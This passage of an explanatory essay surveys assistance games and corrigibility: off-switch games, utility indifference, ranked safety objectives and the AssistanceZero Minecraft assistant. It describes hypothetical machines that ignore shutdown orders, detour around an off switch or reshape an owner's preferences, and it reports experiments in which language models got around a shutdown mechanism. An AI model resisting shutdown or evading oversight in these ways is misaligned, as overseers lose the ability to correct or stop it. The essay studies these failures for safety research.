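2. For each order in the trial, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the order is best under the estimate.
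3. If too many orders fail the check, the robot is probably missing features, and it obeys every order from then on.
4. Otherwise, it starts using its own judgement.

In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots that were missing features, and the others did just as well with it as without it. The test would also help the robot whose features couldn't explain an order to clear half the pile. If its owner gives that order on two mornings out of ten, the robot can't explain 20% of her orders. If it tolerates only 10%, it will obey her from then on.

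The test checks each order separately, so it misses errors that appear only in the pattern of orders. The owner who kept only her newsletters sometimes ordered the robot to recycle the pile and sometimes to leave it alone. Each order is best for one of the two kinds of owner the robot considers, so every order would pass.

The simulated problem itself also has a gap. It has ten actions with random features, and simple geometry shows that if the model has at least nine features, each action is best under some choice of weights. A robot missing one of the ten features will therefore always pass the test. If the features matter equally, the robot loses little, since it can still earn about 95% of the possible reward. It could lose a lot if the missing feature is the one the human cares about most.

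Carey gives a counterexample in which the test fails completely. At each step the human chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the machine treats them as a single action and always performs the worse one. The newspaper robot might have one category, "take the papers out", for both recycling them and leaving them at the door for the neighbour. Its owner orders it to leave them at the door every morning. The robot records each order as "take the papers out", finds that its model predicts her perfectly, and recycles the papers every day after the trial. If the better action were shutting down, the machine would ignore shutdown orders permanently. The test therefore requires the machine to classify actions correctly, instead of requiring a correct prior.

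Bobu and colleagues, who described the arm that misread a person's pushes, proposed having the robot continuously estimate how noisy the person's behavior would have to be for its best hypothesis to explain what she did. If the estimate is very high, the robot's hypotheses probably leave something out, and it learns little from her input. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that such a robot, faced with an action that is very unlikely under every hypothesis, would typically lose confidence in its reading of the situation and choose not to act.

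A machine in the off-switch game would respond to the same evidence in the opposite way, because its incentive to defer falls if it infers that the person makes many mistakes. Behaviour that the machine can't explain may mean that the person makes many mistakes or that the machine's model is wrong. The behaviour alone doesn't show which, so designers have to choose which to assume by default. If they always assume the model is wrong, a robot that fails Milli and colleagues' test because its user is a toddler will obey the toddler permanently.

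### A hard-coded shutdown response

In Carey's game with the sign error, adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference because the faulty machine ignores it. Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down when told to. The machine knows it will obey this instruction, and otherwise acts on its beliefs as before.

The human can now order the machine to play safe, and shut it down if it takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a working machine, which she has 90% of the time, and 0 from a faulty one, so this strategy is worth 0.9 to her. She does better if she uses the override only when θ is 1 and otherwise lets the machine take the risky action. This removes the −2.5 from the original total of −1.05, so the game is worth 1.45.

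The override works whatever the machine believes and however badly it calculates rewards, but only where the instruction can reach the machine. The guarantee fails if the machine expects to gain by avoiding situations where it can receive the instruction. Carey shows this by adding a detour around the point where the human can shut the machine down. The faulty machine is sure that its risky action is good, so it expects the human to order a shutdown only by mistake. Even a small chance of such a mistake gives the machine a reason to take the detour, and the human is again better off never turning it on.

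One response is to reward the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large enough, the faulty machine will no longer avoid the instruction, but the working machine will shut down too, so the human gets nothing from either.

A more careful response is *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues later examined. In Carey's simplest version, once the machine reaches the point where the human can stop it, its reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects from continuing. The machine is then indifferent to being stopped there, but its choice of route depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises its reward. Carey considers a gain as realistic as a loss, since the machine might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power.

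| Design | What the faulty machine does | Value of the game to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Override, no detour | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Override, with a detour | Takes the detour | Negative |
| Detour, large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the working machine | 0 |
| Detour with a small cost, utility indifference | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Detour with a small benefit, utility indifference | Takes the detour | Negative |

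Designers could instead adjust the reward continually so that the machine is indifferent between the routes, but then nothing determines which one it takes. If they break the tie by having it defer to the human, it will defer whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown. Carey points out that this removes the reason for giving the machine any autonomy, and leaves the problem open.

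Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. It should be able to override the machine's actions, and the machine should have no incentive to damage or ignore it and a slight incentive to keep it. All this should hold even if the prior, the reward function and the set of actions are wrong. Engineers might establish that the module can override the machine by examining the module's code. But the incentives are those of the whole machine, and they come from its objective, which may be wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one.

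### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply those incentives directly. The machine's objective has five parts, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 if the machine proposes its action and waits, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
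3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the machine tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how the world scores on a list of side goals, such as preserving the power supply.
5. **The task:** an ordinary reward that lies between −B and B.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of these five parts, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that a lower part can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose B is 10, the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, and any impact penalty is at least 0.5. If the machine acts without asking, it loses 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. It gains nothing on switch access, because asking doesn't affect the switch. It could gain at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on low impact and 20 on the task, for a total of 145.

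Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game like Garber and colleagues', in which each player may know things the other doesn't. If the weights are far enough apart, the machine's best policy is to always ask, keep the switch working, tell the truth and have the least possible impact, and to maximise the task reward within those limits. This holds for any belief about the task and any rate of human error. With such weights, giving the human more information can't make the machine defer less, though it could in the file-deletion game.

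Because the machine is rewarded simply for asking, it also asks when it shouldn't. Robbie would consult Harriet about the second hotel even if he was right about it and her mistakes meant that asking left her worse off. For the same reason, the car would give the toddler the chance to switch it off.

The designers no longer need a correct prior over what people want, but they do need correct versions of the first four parts. Truthfulness requires a definite test of whether each message is true. The switch penalty depends on the machine's beliefs about how its actions affect the switch, so if it doesn't know that a cable powers the switch, it can unplug the cable without penalty. A machine like Carey's, which confuses two actions, might confuse waiting with acting.

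Nayebi allows for some error. If the machine plans perfectly and its learned version of the weighted sum is never off by more than 0.01, the weights above limit the chance of a violation to about 12%. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, so it doesn't cover a truthfulness score that is accurate in almost every conversation but badly wrong in one rare kind. Nayebi sees the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, mainly better data and testing. The available measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but not yet for agents that work for hours.

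A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to new machines the first one creates, which inherit the same five parts, but its condition is very restrictive. The margin by which each safety part outweighs the task must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the total is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the machine values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The newspaper robot, which stayed on to do 99 more days of dishes, discounted future rewards far less.

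### A priority that no amount of work can outweigh

Any weighted sum has a version of this problem, because enough later rewards will outweigh a fixed penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a ranking that doesn't add the levels together.

The paper's other proposal, letting people say that they can't compare two options, doesn't solve the problem of human error. If the person errs and the machine has a single definite estimate of each of her values, deferring is always worse than some alternative. If the machine is uncertain about her values, whether deferring is worse depends on the case. According to the paper, such a machine is likely to defer more often, because several values are harder to learn than one.

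In the paper's account of shutdown, each option specifies whether the machine shuts down and what it does about its task. The human has said either "shut down" or "stay on". The machine must never block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she hasn't, and the value of a task must not depend on whether the machine shuts down.

A utility function can satisfy all of this only if the value of shutting down depends on her command. One such function adds a bonus for obeying her to the value of the task, with the bonus larger than any difference in value between tasks. A machine may fail to learn such a function from examples. If the data omit the command, it will learn to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often, and if they usually left the machine on, it will block shutdown. The paper therefore recommends building the bonus in and learning only the value of the tasks.

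No finite bonus for obeying is large enough for every case. If the newspaper robot gets 100 for obeying and each morning's recycling is worth 5, then 21 more mornings outweigh the bonus. With an infinite bonus, the robot couldn't choose between tasks, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3. A *lexicographic* utility solves both problems. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. This utility is *non-Archimedean*, which means that no number of gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying.

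Putting an instruction in a higher-priority part of the prompt doesn't have the same effect. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence over user messages.

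The lexicographic ranking protects only the shutdown command. The machine still uses the second level to decide whether to ask before acting, and there its prior and the human's error rate matter as much as before. Robbie would still book the first hotel without asking if he believed it was worth between −10 and 90, although he would stop if Harriet told him to. The paper also assumes that people make no mistakes about shutdown itself, because the instruction is so simple, but this assumption doesn't hold for the toddler.

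Carey's detour is a problem here too. The model treats the command as given, but a real machine might influence whether its owner gives it. Obeying "shut down" and obeying "stay on" score the same at the first level. If a robot that is off can't recycle anything, the second level favours staying on, so the robot has a reason to stay out of its owner's earshot.

The designers could extend the priority to commands that never arrive, but a strict priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. In the paper's example, a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive, because any drive could kill someone. Similarly, the newspaper robot could never carry a pile upstairs if doing so made it even slightly less likely to hear its owner. The paper argues that shutdown is easier to handle than most moral rules, because the instruction is clear and other safeguards can deal with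 the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

### Treating actions as signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the prior the same and change how the robot interprets what people do. In their block-building example, two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will add one each. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

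Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 20%, and the person puts her block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the second. The probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape, even if she wanted the first.

Now suppose she knows that the robot reasons in this way and occasionally makes mistakes. If she wants the second shape, she should put her block on top, which only the second shape allows, because a block at the side is slightly more likely to be misunderstood. A robot that expects her to think of this will infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. If it assumes that she always picks the better option, seeing that block will raise its probability for the first shape to 100% from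 any starting point above zero.

They prove that this reasoning gives the best strategy for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and the person must lose nothing by signalling. The first condition means she needs at least as many actions as there are goals, so a yes or a no can distinguish only two goals.

Without a correct prior, the robot needs an extremely accurate model of the person. If its prior for the first shape is 1% and it slips at the rate used in the paper's main example, someone who wants the second shape gains only about 0.017 points out of 2 by putting her block on top. To switch to the first shape when it sees a block at the side, the robot has to assume that someone who wants the second shape would put her block on top for this gain at least 98 times in 99.

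If she is actually working alone, the robot will misread her. Suppose 99% of people want the second shape and the robot's prior reflects this. A robot that treats their actions as signals earns them 1.01 on average, while one that correctly assumes they are working alone earns them 1.98. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. This holds in the example because a person who has learned the convention can get either shape. But they use "corrigible" to mean only that she can direct the robot to any goal on its list, so she can't direct it to a goal that isn't listed, and the game has no off switch.

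### Obeying people and benefiting them

Even an obedient machine, one that always shuts down when told to, may leave people worse off. Carey and Everitt worked out what else is needed for it to benefit them, and Nayebi restates their two further conditions for the one-round game:

- **Vigilance:** the human tells it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, the action is worse on average than shutting down.
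- **Caution:** shutting down at the start is worth at least zero to her on average.

Carey and Everitt proved that if the machine is obedient and both conditions hold, the human's expected payoff is at least zero, whatever the machine's prior.

Obedience alone does not guarantee that a machine benefits people. If the newspaper owner wants to keep half the piles but approves every one without looking, a perfectly obedient robot loses her 5 points a pile on average. Caution fails if shutting down is harmful, as it might be for a car on a motorway. A machine can also benefit someone without deferring to her, as Robbie does when he is right about the second hotel and books it without asking. Nayebi proves that neither deference nor benefit implies the other, and has to assume vigilance and caution to show that the machine with five ranked objectives benefits people. As printed, the version for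 many rounds guarantees a benefit only if the machine makes no errors and every safe step earns the highest possible reward.

Vigilance is demanding because it requires the human to have accurate beliefs about what the machine is likely to do. The warehouse operator gains 430 on average from a safe grasp and loses 840 from a hazardous one. Suppose 40% of grasps are hazardous but she believes that only 10% are. Her prior, rather than the robot's, is wrong here, so she values an unknown grasp at +303 when it is actually worth −78. She approves it, and an obedient robot will carry it out.

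## Do assistance games shrink the specification problem or move it?

Each of these safeguards depends on someone getting part of it right, such as the code of a shutdown module, a test of truthfulness or the operator's estimate of how often a grasp is hazardous. Assistance games depend on their designers in the same way. They appeal to researchers because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people want, and a machine that learned this from people wouldn't need its designers to write one. But the designers still have to write down other things, which may or may not be easier to get right.

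### What the designers write down

Suppose two robots decide how much of the newspaper pile to clear. One has a fixed reward function and the other plays an assistance game. Their designers have to supply the following:

| | Fixed reward function | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What can matter | A list of features | A list of features |
| How much each feature matters | One weight per feature | A prior over the weights |
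| How choices reflect wishes | Nothing | A human model |
| Available actions | The machine's | The machine's and the person's |
| Whose preferences count | Whoever the weights favour | Whoever plays "the human" |

Both robots also need a description of how the world responds to their actions, and a discount factor for later rewards.

Designers of an assistance game don't have to choose exact weights, but they do have to supply a model of the human, which the other robot doesn't need. Listing the features is as much work as before, and so is deciding whose preferences count. Suppose three people share the house, and recycling the papers is worth +5 to two of them and −15 to the third. The robot recycles the papers if it follows the majority, but keeps them if it adds up the values, because the total is −5. A robot could know all three people's preferences perfectly and still have no way to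 choose between these rules.

The designers also have to decide what θ, the hidden description of what the person wants, stands for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it could be a person's welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense, or how she feels from day to day. Her welfare may be fixed, but she may not know what it is, and it could be related to her behaviour in very complicated ways. Her mood is easier to infer from what she does, but it changes, whereas θ is fixed in the standard game.

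### A range instead of a number

The strongest reason to think the problem shrinks is that designers can write a prior without knowing the correct reward function, as long as they give it some probability. The owner who kept family obituaries had weights of 1 for floor space, 1 for fire safety and 5 for the obituaries, so she wanted half the pile cleared. If designers fix the weight on obituaries at 1, clearing everything scores 2 and clearing half scores 1, so the robot throws the obituaries out every time, whatever she tells it. If they instead give some probability to weights above 2, the robot can learn from her orders to stop at half.

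If each of the three weights could take 100 values, there would be a million combinations. The designers of a fixed reward function have to pick the right combination, or one that leads to the same choices, while the designers of an assistance game can give every combination the same probability. Six orders from the owner who wanted only her newsletter were enough to overcome a prior of one in a million.

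Designers of an assistance game can also include a feature that they only suspect matters, without having to guess its weight. In a fixed reward function, they would have to choose that weight and could get it wrong. If the feature doesn't matter, the machine can learn that its weight is zero, although it may fail to do so if the feature is closely correlated with one that does matter.

Hadfield-Menell made a more general argument to Filan, that anyone who specifies a machine's behaviour is specifying the right response to everything it could observe, and people can't imagine that many situations, especially strange ones. An assistance game spreads this work over the machine's lifetime, because it builds an expectation of continued oversight into the mathematics. Companies already adjust their systems as goals change, but they take a long time to discover an unintended effect and longer to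 measure it. His example was Facebook, which had features for how much people engaged with the site but none for how much they regretted it.

He also suggested where priors might come from. A company with many users could fit a prior to data. Someone analysing the worst case would want as broad a set of objectives as possible. A machine could also learn something from the state of the world when it is first turned on, as Rohin Shah has proposed, because people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves. A robot that finds newspapers stacked in date order has evidence that someone wants them that way before anyone gives it an instruction. But Hadfield-Menell said that much of the analysis of assistance games lacks a rigorous account of priors, and that one aspect of the problem would take a couple of PhD theses or more.

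*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with methods that first learn a reward function and then pursue it. A machine that learns and acts in the same process can focus on learning what affects its choice of actions. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a machine that can only design computer chips has no reason to learn a person's views on anything else. Its designers might give it ten measures of a good chip and a prior over how much each one matters.

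Russell makes the most ambitious claim in *Human Compatible*, where he argues that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling machines far more capable than people. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, present the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the human and machine earned and what the best pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned.

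Their game needs no prior, but its designers still have to list the possible preferences and actions. The assistant also relies on seeing the reward after every round. If the newspaper owner had to supply that reward by scoring the robot's work each morning, the guarantee would be only as good as her scores. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning the best assistance in an adaptive setting.

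### Correct, or close enough?

Neth doubts that any of this helps with deference, because a correct prior is "presumably" as hard to specify as a correct reward function. He gives no further argument for this, and he assumes the prior must be correct, though a roughly correct one may be enough.

Robbie's first hotel shows how much room for error there is. The hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. Suppose Robbie's designers get the width of this range right but place it too high. The limit on Harriet's error rate, min(G, L)/(G + L), determines how far off they can be before he stops asking her:

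| Harriet's error rate | How much too high Robbie's range can be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31 points |
| 5% | 21 points |
| 10% | 15 points |
| 20% | 7 points |
| 30% | 0.4 points |

If she errs 5% of the time, Robbie asks her unless his range is more than 21 points too high or 41 points too low. A machine with a fixed reward function would assign the hotel a single value and never ask. So for this decision, a good enough prior is a much weaker requirement than a correct reward.

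This doesn't fully answer Neth. The margin almost disappears as Harriet becomes less reliable, and the designers don't know in advance how reliable she will be. A real machine would also face thousands of kinds of decision, and its prior would have to be within the margin for each one. Wherever the prior falls outside the margin, the machine will act without asking, and its own calculations won't reveal the mistake.

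### Strong assumptions or weak guarantees

Neth generalises his criticism into a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that a machine will defer. Any such proof must make assumptions about how the machine reasons and what it knows. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, allow interesting proofs, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weak assumptions cover more machines, but very little can be proved from them. He allows that some assumptions in between might be "just right", though he thinks we know too little about future machines to tell.

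Several results suggest that weakening the assumptions about the prior moves the specification problem to other assumptions. The off-switch theorem holds for almost any prior but assumes that the human never errs. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function, and their results mostly show that a slightly wrong model of the human can ruin the inference. The algorithms for repeated games need no prior, but they assume that the machine sees its reward.

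The dilemma is less of a problem for people who aren't seeking a guarantee. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. He didn't think that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, but he thought the models could show which designs were likely to fail and why. Neth doesn't object to that use, and says his argument is compatible with the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along. He asks only for more solid foundations.

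### When the safeguard shares the fault

Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, including cases where the machine is ignoring its operators. If the button works only when the prior and the reward function are free of serious errors, it fails in those cases, so even a modest chance of error matters.

Suppose one machine in ten has a faulty model of what people want. If the machine consults that model to decide whether to obey the switch, as in Carey's game with the sign error, the switch may fail in all of the faulty machines, leaving 10% of all machines both harmful and impossible to stop. A separate shutdown module that also fails one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce this to 1% because the model and the module would rarely fail together.

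Carey adds that fixing some kinds of misspecification still leaves a machine incorrigible with respect to the others, so he doesn't think the theorems about deference can replace a working shutdown button. This is a good argument for adding a separate safeguard to an assistance game, but not for going back to a fixed reward function, which needs the same safeguard.

The human model is the easiest part of the design to overlook, because it looks like a fact about the world. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed that once designers specify a fixed model of how the human behaves, finding the machine's best strategy is an ordinary planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. The person becomes part of the machine's environment, so an error in the human model is an error about how that environment works, as an error about gravity would be.

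Having people state their preferences directly doesn't avoid this because, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan, any message needs a code that the person and the machine share. He said a code turns a preference specification problem into "a preference specification specification problem". A person could encode any amount of information about what she wants in a series of left and right turns, but if the machine reads the code slightly differently, it could do the opposite of what she asked. Watching what she does for her own purposes reveals less but is more robust, since it relies only on people roughly doing what they want.

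### Doubting that there is a utility function

A prior over utility functions assumes that one of them is correct, however broad the prior is. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that being unsure which utility function a person has differs from being unsure whether she has one. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of uncertainty.

Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Suppose the newspaper owner values both a tidy hall and her memories, and no exchange rate between them is correct. Even if the robot's prior included every possible rate, the probabilities would add up to 100%, leaving nothing for the possibility that no correct rate exists. Spizzirri also argues that assuming a utility function only relocates Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be.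 Designers make this assumption before they have any data, and it is itself a claim about values.

One reply, proposed by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, is to change the model so that people can say they can't compare two options. Spizzirri considers such approaches a real improvement but says they only postpone the problem. When the machine acts, it has to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and asking every time isn't practical on a large scale. This objection is strong against a machine that acts alone but weaker against deference, because the off-switch game is meant to encourage asking the person.

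Spizzirri's case also depends on how far one accepts Berlin's critique. He writes in one place that the critique shows the utility-function assumption to be false, but elsewhere makes his argument conditional on Berlin being correct. Even if Berlin is right, a fixed reward function makes the same assumption without any uncertainty. Spizzirri himself calls Russell's approach a genuine structural improvement.

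He also warns that a machine's own success can change what its goals mean. Suppose an assistant has learned to get its user's consent before doing anything important. As she comes to trust it, she approves things she would once have refused. The assistant still gets her consent, but it is no longer clear that this is the kind its designers had in mind.

Neth mentions a related worry that Robbie might have an incentive to change Harriet's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, the newspaper robot could spend a month persuading its owner that old papers are a burden. It has an incentive to do this if its reward depends on her new preferences, so its designers have to decide whether to count the preferences she had before the robot arrived or the ones she has now.

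Spizzirri thinks the solution is a machine that can use continued contact with people to revise the concepts it uses to understand values. He leaves open whether anyone can build one.

### Which mistakes does evidence correct?

Both sides of this argument are right about some kinds of mistake. Designers can get a weight wrong, leave something out, misunderstand how people choose, or build a machine that does serious harm before it has learned anything:

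| Mistake | Fixed reward function | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Poor weights, or a poor prior that includes the truth | Stays until someone rewrites it | Evidence corrects it, if the machine collects any |
| An objective or feature left out | Stays | Stays, often with growing confidence in something false |
| A wrong human model | Doesn't arise | Usually stays, and more evidence can make things worse |
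| Irreversible harm at the start | Depends on the weights | Depends on the prior |

**A poor prior.** The problem shrinks if the prior is poor but has full support, because evidence can correct it, whereas a poor reward function stays wrong unless someone notices. But the machine has to receive that evidence. The newspaper robot is 99% sure the papers are rubbish, and still allows that its owner may want them. If it thinks she gives one wrong answer in twenty, though, it recycles the pile without asking and never learns that she wants to keep it.

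If the prior excludes an objective, no amount of evidence can restore it, so this part of the specification problem is as large as before. It may even be harder to see. A robot with a fixed reward function that omits obituaries will neglect them predictably, but a robot that learns may obey its owner for months before it meets the case its prior left out, and by then she may have stopped checking.

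A wrong human model is a new problem, because a machine with a fixed reward function doesn't infer anything from people's choices. Some errors in the model, such as a wrong noise level, can be harmless, but others make the machine's help worse than no help.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a person who doesn't yet know what she likes and has to find out by trying things. Hadfield-Menell, who worked on it, compared her to a visitor from a society with no tea or coffee. The visitor's first choice of drink is weak evidence of what she will want next week. In simulations averaged over 100,000 runs, an assistant with the correct model of how the person learned improved results for most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed she already knew what she liked and made only occasional errors could leave her worse off than having no assistant.

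**Irreversible harm.** Even if evidence would eventually correct a robot's prior, the robot may first make a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose the pile may contain the only copy of a legal document, that the owner would lose 10,000 points if it were recycled, and that recycling is otherwise worth 5. The true chance that the document is there is one in a hundred, but the robot's prior puts it at one in a million. Its expected loss, L, is then only 0.01, so it will recycle the papers without asking if the owner gives more than about one wrong answer in 500. She loses 95 points on average when it does. The owner of the newsletters started with the same odds against her and lost five copies before the robot learned, but here the only copy is gone before the robot can learn anything.

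Neth lists other irreversible changes a capable machine might make, from using up an irreplaceable resource to causing human extinction. Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan that a machine's freedom to change the world should depend on how much it knows about what people want. That would help, but the designers would have to write a rule for it that works before the machine has much evidence.

### An assistant that works

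AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues trained to help people build houses in Minecraft, is a useful test because its designers had to make all of these choices for a working machine. Their experiment had over 10^400 possible objectives, while earlier experiments had about ten or fewer, such as which gemstones to collect.

The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each correct change to the building earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one costs a point. (The printed formula has its terms the wrong way round, so it would reward the pair for moving away from the blueprint. The text gives the correct version.)

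The prior over blueprints came from a collection of houses rather than being written by hand. Participants in an earlier study had built the houses when asked to make any house they liked, and the larger ones were scaled down to fit. A neural network trained on these houses learned to predict, from what had happened so far, the person's next action and which of ten block types the person wanted at each location. The assistant used both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and chose the one that looked best. A standard reinforcement learning method did badly at the same task. Most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

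When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded this simpler assistant only for its own blocks, it did slightly better. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no credit for the person's work may have an incentive to keep her from doing any. One thing designers have to get right is how the reward is shared between the players.

#### The human model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. Two learned to build by maximising the reward, and one of these approximated noisy rationality, the assumption behind much of the theory of deference. Three imitated people, using 18 recorded sessions with five players, and three combined imitation with planning. The table gives the best version of each approach that used the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people did when building alone.

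| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained by reward and planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately noisily rational model was by far the worst predictor, and it built much faster than any person did. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with a mixture of imitation and planning did best overall. This is direct evidence that training with a convenient human model can produce a poor assistant. It also shows that a usable model needn't require many people's data, since five people supplied all the recordings.

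#### Results with people

Paired with the chosen human model, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179. A comparison assistant built about 3% of the house. It had first learned to predict people's actions and then to imitate an expert helper, much like the early stages of training a language model.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an experienced human player. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7, and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often broke the rest.

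#### What it leaves untested

The experiment strongly supports the claim that a machine can learn objectives from a set far too large to list by hand. It also tests what happens when the human model is wrong, both in the comparisons between models and in the study with real people. It provides much less evidence about the other kinds of mistake.

The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had a good prior. Every objective the assistant could consider was an arrangement of blocks, so the reward couldn't express a player's wish to lay the roof herself or to build in peace, although the study asked people only to complete the blueprint. A wrong block was also easy to remove by breaking it.

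When the assistant broke the extra blocks, it was treating a correction as evidence about the blueprint, as the theory predicts. But it couldn't ask for permission, and because the person had no off switch or other way to stop it, the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would have let her stop it.

### Goals written in ordinary language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The possible objectives would be a large collection of tasks described in ordinary language. One language model would simulate the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more questions, because it would be rewarded for the result of the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the person, because the judge would compare the result with what the person actually wanted. For a programming assistant,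 the objective could be a set of tests, some hidden from the person, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the person hadn't noticed.

Stating objectives in ordinary language removes the need for a fixed list of features, which is a large gain. A designer who had never thought of obituaries could still include "clear the pile but keep anything about my family" in the prior. But somebody has to choose the collection of tasks, instruct the model that plays the human and trust the model that acts as judge. If the judge doesn't recognise an obituary as family-related, the reward will be wrong even though the prior contains the objective.

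Researchers have begun to work on parts of this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to language-model agents and describes users' intentions in ordinary language. Its assistant plans with one model of the user but is tested with another, so its model is never exactly correct. This is more realistic than the usual assumption of a correct model, although the test users are simulated.

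*MindZero* (2026) goes further by having the helper propose possible goals itself, instead of choosing from a list, as it watches someone assemble two coloured blocks. The helper isn't much use if it waits too long, but it can incur large penalties if it commits too early to the wrong goal. Designers no longer have to list the objectives, but they have to rely on the helper to propose the person's true goal, which effectively has zero probability until then.

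Another approach is to stop inferring objectives altogether. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that even the set of possible goals can be difficult to identify. They propose a machine that increases a person's ability to control her environment, known as *empowerment*, whatever her goals are. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this idea to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

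Empowerment needs no prior over what people want, and it could discourage some irreversible actions because they take choices away. But control over the environment is itself a fixed objective that designers have to define. If the newspaper robot leaves the pile alone, its owner can still read the papers or throw them out tomorrow, whereas clearing the hall lets her use the space. Designers have to decide which choices count before the robot can calculate which action gives her more control.
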